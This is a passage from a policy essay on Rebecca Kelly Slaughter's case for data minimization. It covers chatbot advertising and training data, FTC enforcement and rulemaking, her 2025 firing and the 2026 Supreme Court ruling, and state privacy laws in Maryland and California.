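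OpenAI chooses ads for ChatGPT users on its free and cheapest plans by the topic of the current conversation, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Slaughter accepts contextual advertising, and this seems to qualify. But she had in mind ads beside an article that anyone might read, whereas a conversation may be about the user's own illness or debts. OpenAI's European policy also provides for personalized ads that draw on past chats, with the user's consent, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*.

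Some chatbot companies also pass data to outside trackers. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested nine services and found that several sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular user. Slaughter's rule clearly excludes this sharing, because a chatbot can answer questions without an ad tracker.

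### Text scraped from the public web

Developers also train algorithms on enormous amounts of text copied from public websites, much of it containing personal information. Slaughter's test is a poor fit for this practice, because a person whose old blog ends up in a training set did not request a service from the developer.

One reading is that the developer needs none of the blogger's data and so may not take it. This would protect her, but the same reasoning would stop a search engine from indexing any page that names her. Another reading is that the chatbot's customers requested a service and her blog helps provide it, which would permit almost any scraping. Slaughter probably would not want the second reading, since she objects to ad networks that track people who never chose to deal with them, but her wording does not exclude it.

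European and American law differ on this point. King and colleagues cite legal research finding that the GDPR covers personal data even when it is public. A developer that scrapes it needs a legal basis, typically contract, consent or "legitimate interest", meaning the company's own interest when it outweighs the person's. Europe thus lets a company train on personal data if it can justify doing so. Under its policy, OpenAI uses two of these bases for ads, asking for consent to personalize them and relying on legitimate interest for generic ones.

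California's privacy law, the strongest in the United States, excludes most publicly available information. It gives residents rights over their personal data, such as deleting it or opting out of its sale, but does not prohibit companies from collecting it. King and colleagues found that state privacy laws generally do not regulate AI training explicitly, so it is often unclear how they apply to chats. A separate California law on training data, effective in 2026, requires only high-level summaries of the data developers used.

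### Would limits slow AI and protect the largest firms?

AI developers could object that a law taking away their users' chats would remove one of the few sources of training text that are still growing. Language models improved partly because they trained on ever more text. Developers say they have already scraped as much of the English-language web as they can, and more websites now block them.

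Developers have alternatives, including licensed text, paid volunteers and chats with personal details removed. They already do without the chats of some business and paying customers, which suggests that they can bear some loss. But they can currently make up the difference with chats from people on free plans, so this does not show what would happen if they had to do without everyone's. Developers disclose so little about their training data that outsiders can hardly estimate how much they would lose.

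Slaughter herself raised the concern about competition in her 2021 paper, warning that companies with large stores of data can train better algorithms and that new rivals may never catch up. A limit on new collection could make this worse, because an established developer would keep a model trained on years of conversations, while a new developer could not collect any.

Her rule partly addresses this because it limits use as well as collection. If it covered data that companies already hold, the established developer could not train its next model on the old chats either. Google and Meta would lose the advantage of drawing on data from their other products, which a small rival cannot match. But existing models would remain, as Alexa's did, and their owners would keep their head start. Ordering them to delete lawfully built models would be much harder to justify than it was for Everalbum.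 So a minimization rule would help competition most if it came before a few companies had trained on everyone's data. By 2025, the six developers that King and colleagues studied already had, by some estimates, nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

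## Who can impose limits on data collection

The last of the five assumptions that Slaughter rejects is that the FTC can do little about data abuses until Congress passes a law. She would welcome a law, but she argued in *Wait But Why?* that the agency could already sue companies over unfair practices, write limits on collection into settlement orders, and issue a general rule.

### One company at a time

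In an unfairness suit, the FTC has to show substantial injury, which is hard when a company sells a woman's location and she loses no money. According to Slaughter's slides for *Privacy in Peril*, her April 2026 testimony in California, a court held in the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava that selling "encyclopedic information" about people plausibly causes such an injury, and that an invasion of privacy can itself be one. "Plausibly" means only that the FTC could proceed with its case.

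The wording of the final order matters because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2019 Slaughter voted against privacy settlements with Facebook and YouTube because she thought the orders left the companies' incentives unchanged.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC privacy order. The law firm Kelley Drye called the resulting order the agency's most prescriptive privacy agreement ever, and noted that even Slaughter described it as "exceptional". She still wanted to take the company to court. She warned that the settlement did not restrict how Facebook collects or uses data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*. The article also reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. In 2023 the FTC began a proceeding to change the order, alleging that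 it had not worked well enough.

The YouTube case concerned behavioral ads shown to children without their parents' consent. Google and YouTube paid $170 million and agreed to ask everyone who uploads a video whether it is for children, and to run only contextual ads on videos labeled that way. Slaughter compared the order to a fence with only three sides in her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019), because it did not make YouTube check the answers. A creator who lied would earn more, and so would YouTube, which kept 45% of the ad revenue. She expected toy companies such as Mattel to answer honestly, but not the many small or foreign channels that the FTC would struggle to reach.

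Slaughter wanted YouTube to use software to find mislabeled videos, since the company already sorted videos by age group. Her colleagues Joseph Simons and Christine Wilson replied that this would be an "empty gesture" that could give parents a false sense of security and restrict content meant for other audiences. Mislabeling did turn out to be a problem, on well-known channels as well as obscure ones. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC charges that it had failed to mark some of its YouTube videos as made for children.

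In both 2019 cases the FTC could demand civil penalties, which it usually cannot do in a first privacy case. Slaughter's complaint was therefore less about the agency's legal powers than about how her colleagues used them. That is a problem for her claim that the FTC could act without Congress, because the agency needs a majority of commissioners willing to act as well as the legal authority to do so.

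Later orders came closer to what she wanted. Mobilewalla, another data broker, got location data from the automated auctions that sell ad space in apps. Bidders in these auctions receive details about the person who will see the ad, and the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept those details even when it lost the auction. According to Slaughter's slides, the company tracked people at domestic violence shelters and union organizing events, and built demographic profiles of racial justice protesters in 2020. A settlement announced in December 2024 bars Mobilewalla from collecting data in these auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

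This ban on secondary use applies regardless of what Mobilewalla discloses, but it binds only Mobilewalla. Other bidders in the same auctions still receive the same kind of data. Slaughter conceded in 2021 that "one-off enforcement cases have their limits", which is why she also wanted a rule.

### How the FTC makes a rule

Most federal agencies can publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue the final version. Since 1975 the FTC has had to follow a longer procedure when it writes general rules against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 18 of the FTC Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022) describes the main steps:

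1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the issue and invites responses.
2. It must find that the practice is widespread, based on its own past orders or on other evidence.
3. It sends a proposed rule to its oversight committees in Congress, waits 30 days, then publishes it for comment.
4. It holds a hearing on disputed facts, at which witnesses testify and may face cross-examination.
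5. The officer who presided over the hearing recommends a decision.
6. The FTC issues the final rule and explains how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy.

The last step would be especially hard for a rule that ended targeted advertising, because estimates of what tracking is worth vary so widely from study to study. Industry lawyers could question the FTC's economists about each study.

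Slaughter said in 2019 that the FTC had avoided the rulemaking procedure nicknamed Mag-Moss as "not worth the trouble". Since 1980 the agency had used it to update old rules but not to create new ones. She admitted that a data rule might take years and take staff time away from enforcement. But a company that breaks such a rule can face civil penalties for a first violation, and a rule covers every company within the FTC's jurisdiction. She also thought the evidence gathered would help Congress if it decided to pass a law. She said the worst outcome would be for years to pass without Congress acting or the FTC even starting on a rule.

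The FTC removed some of its self-imposed rulemaking steps in July 2021. In August 2022 it voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on "commercial surveillance" and data security, with Slaughter, then-chair Lina Khan and Alvaro Bedoya in favor. Among many other questions, the FTC asked whether a rule should require data minimization or limit companies to using data for the purpose for which people had provided it.

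### The case for leaving it to Congress

Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, the two Republicans who voted no, argued that national privacy rules should come from Congress. Slaughter said that industry representatives had often made a similar argument to her, namely that a data rule involves value judgments that unelected commissioners should not make.

The argument for leaving these limits to Congress is strong. Someone has to decide how much advertising revenue a small website should lose so that its readers can avoid tracking, and no expert can settle that from evidence alone. Voters can remove a legislator who gets it wrong. Congress has also passed separate privacy laws for particular kinds of data, which suggests that it knows how to regulate data when it wants to. It gave the FTC a slow procedure for making general rules, so it probably did not want the agency to redesign a large part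 of the internet economy.

Phillips added that the FTC seemed to be considering bans on targeted advertising, facial recognition and automated decisions, although it had never found any of these practices unfair. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act had just passed a House committee with bipartisan support, and Wilson feared that its opponents would use the FTC's notice as an "excuse to derail" it.

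The courts might also have stopped a broad rule. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine two months earlier to strike down a climate regulation. Section 18 clearly lets the FTC define unfair practices but does not mention personal data.

In 2021, Slaughter argued that declining to write a rule is also a value judgment, because it assumes that the market is working. She also argued that Congress gave the FTC the power to write rules, so refusing to use it would ignore the will of Congress. FTC rules give companies advance notice of what the law already forbids. Slaughter said the agency cannot make lawful conduct illegal by "regulatory fiat", since it "can only write rules that address conduct that already violates the FTC Act".

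Her second answer is the strongest. The unfairness test requires the FTC to weigh injuries against benefits, so Congress has already asked the commissioners to make judgments of this kind. Section 18 also doesn't require the FTC to win a case before it makes a rule, since other evidence of a widespread practice is enough.

Her third answer is legally correct, but it does not settle much. If the FTC has never found targeted advertising unfair, a company can hardly know that its ads already violate the FTC Act, and the rule would in practice be the first decision that they do. It is also hard to call a rule a clarification while promising that it would "effectively disable" a whole form of advertising. The more change the rule would bring, the more it looks like the kind of decision the Supreme Court reserves for Congress.

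A narrower rule, starting with data brokers that sell precise locations, would have been easier to defend because the FTC could have built on court rulings and its own orders. Slaughter did not insist on a broad rule, and she told privacy professionals in 2021 that she had "no certainty" that the evidence would support a minimization rule.

### No rule, and no independent FTC

In *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, published soon after the notice, Kelley Drye predicted that such a broad inquiry was unlikely to produce a rule soon, and it never did. Phillips and Wilson had both left by the spring of 2023, and for about a year the three commissioners who had voted for the notice were the FTC's only members. They still did not propose a rule, so Phillips's and Wilson's votes cannot explain the failure.

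Congress did not impose limits either. The bill that Wilson wanted to protect would have required data minimization nationwide, but would also have overridden most state privacy laws. California's leaders objected, and the bill never reached a vote of the full House.

President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025. He wrote to them that their "continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these in his letters. Both commissioners sued, but Bedoya later left the case to look for other work.

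On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. It struck down the limit on removing FTC commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people, Democracy Docket reported in *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The decision also affects other agencies that Congress set up to be independent, though Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as different, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Slaughter joined New York University's law school that September.

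The ruling partly answers the complaint about unelected commissioners, because voters can now hold the president responsible for what the FTC does. It also makes any limit the FTC imposes less secure. A president who dislikes a rule can replace the commissioners who enforce it, and a company with allies in the White House may be able to ignore it.

The FTC has meanwhile moved back toward disclosure, which its August 2026 draft on personalized pricing emphasizes. In personalized pricing, a seller uses data about a customer to decide what to charge her. Under a disclosure rule, a shoe shop may use her browsing history to set the price if it tells her so. Slaughter's rule would forbid this because the shop doesn't need her browsing history to sell her shoes.

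### The warning to California

Two months before the ruling, Slaughter testified by video to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, also called CalPrivacy. She still maintained that her removal was unlawful, and the agency's agenda listed her as a former commissioner. Only part of her talk repeated her earlier argument against notice and consent. She now said that privacy was in danger because "unchecked commercial surveillance has collided with unbalanced executive power", and that each made the other worse.

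Companies collect the data first. Slaughter told the board that Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel gathered 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices and attached more than 1,000 behavioral labels to people. The data could reveal who went to a religious service, a reproductive health clinic or a political rally.

The government can then buy the data. Customers of the same companies included the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. Police normally need a warrant to get such data directly, but Jennifer Urban, who chairs CalPrivacy's board, said at the meeting that federal law appears not to restrict these purchases.

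The FTC is supposed to restrain the companies, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to oversee the government's own surveillance programs. Trump fired members of both. Slaughter argued that a commissioner can go easy on a president's allies even without an explicit threat, because "the mere possibility of removal distorts institutional judgment". She said the FTC had already become a political weapon, citing its demand for documents from Media Matters, a nonprofit that had criticized Elon Musk's social network X. A federal court called the demand "a retaliatory act".

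Slaughter added that the government can use pressure to get data it cannot buy, citing the administration's threats against law firms, universities and broadcasters. She argued that the dominance of a few platforms makes this easier, because one company that gives in can expose data on almost the whole population.

Her most recent example was the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Defense Department. In her account, Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused. The administration then ended the contract and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened to stop other government contractors from doing business with it. She added that OpenAI "quickly stepped in". She did not mention that the two sides were also arguing about fully autonomous weapons.

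Anthropic's dispute with the government is good evidence that a company can face serious consequences for refusing its terms. It is weaker evidence for Slaughter's claim about data, because the dispute was about what the government could do with an AI system, not about handing over users' records. Still, such a system makes purchased data more dangerous, since it could sort through location records that no human staff would have time to read.

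The data broker example does not fully fit her timeline either. The FTC brought that case while Slaughter was a commissioner, so federal agencies were buying the data when commissioners were still protected from removal. An independent FTC eventually acted but did not prevent the purchases. This strengthens the case for data minimization, which would protect people whoever is president, but weakens the suggestion that independent agencies had the problem under control.

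Slaughter asked states to require data minimization, because "you can't strongarm data that doesn't exist". She also asked that state enforcers pursue data brokers and surveillance advertisers, and work together against national companies. Finally, she asked states to let individuals sue companies, since a president cannot stop private lawsuits by replacing commissioners.

She also made the point about nonexistent data in 2021, but only as a side benefit of data minimization. It has since become her main argument for minimization, and it is a good one because it does not depend on how much targeted ads are worth. However, the government could still demand some location data under any version of her rule, because a phone company has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call.

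In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals called the session remarkable, partly because CalPrivacy has no authority over how the government uses personal data. The agency can only limit the supply of that data, by restricting what companies collect and sell.

### What the states have done

Maryland has come closest to her proposal. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Companies may collect sensitive data, such as health information and precise location, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell it.

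Maryland's law is less strict than Slaughter about how companies use data. A company may use data for a new, incompatible purpose if the consumer consents, and adults have to opt out of targeted advertising if they don't want it. The law also gives people no new right to sue, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. If his office lacks the staff or interest to enforce the law, its strict wording will make little difference.

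California judges necessity by the purposes for which a company collected the data, or other compatible purposes it disclosed, which leaves companies more room. But the state has begun to enforce the limit. According to Hall, Wiese and colleagues in *2026 Summer Privacy Webinar Presentation Slides* (2026), General Motors settled with California's attorney general for $12.76 million on May 8, 2026, in a case about data minimization and sales to data brokers. They list other recent California cases, against Ford and the streaming company PlayOn Sports, that were at least partly about whether people could easily opt out. The General Motors case went further by challenging the collection and sale themselves.

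The payment is tiny by the standard Slaughter applied to Facebook. General Motors takes in more than $180 billion a year, so $12.76 million is less than 40 minutes of revenue. Private lawsuits could make breaking the law much more expensive, which is also why businesses oppose them. People can honestly disagree about what a word like "necessary" means, and a company that guessed wrong could face claims from millions of customers at once.

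Congress could override all of these laws, which is known as federal preemption. Maureen Mahoney reported at CalPrivacy's board meeting on May 1, 2026, that the agency expected a comprehensive privacy bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy's Positions on Pending Legislation*). Another House draft would replace state laws on financial privacy and security. The Commerce Department was reviewing state AI laws under an executive order but had not yet published its list. The board saw preemption as a material risk to California's protections, according to Alston & Bird's *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy* (2026).

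The bills threaten state privacy laws more than the executive order does, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. They also give reason to reconsider Slaughter's older hope for a federal law. She would get most of what she wants from a national law that required data minimization and let states go further. But if the law relied on notice and consent and overrode state laws, Americans would have less protection than Maryland's residents have now, and the only public agency left to enforce it might be an FTC that answers to the president.
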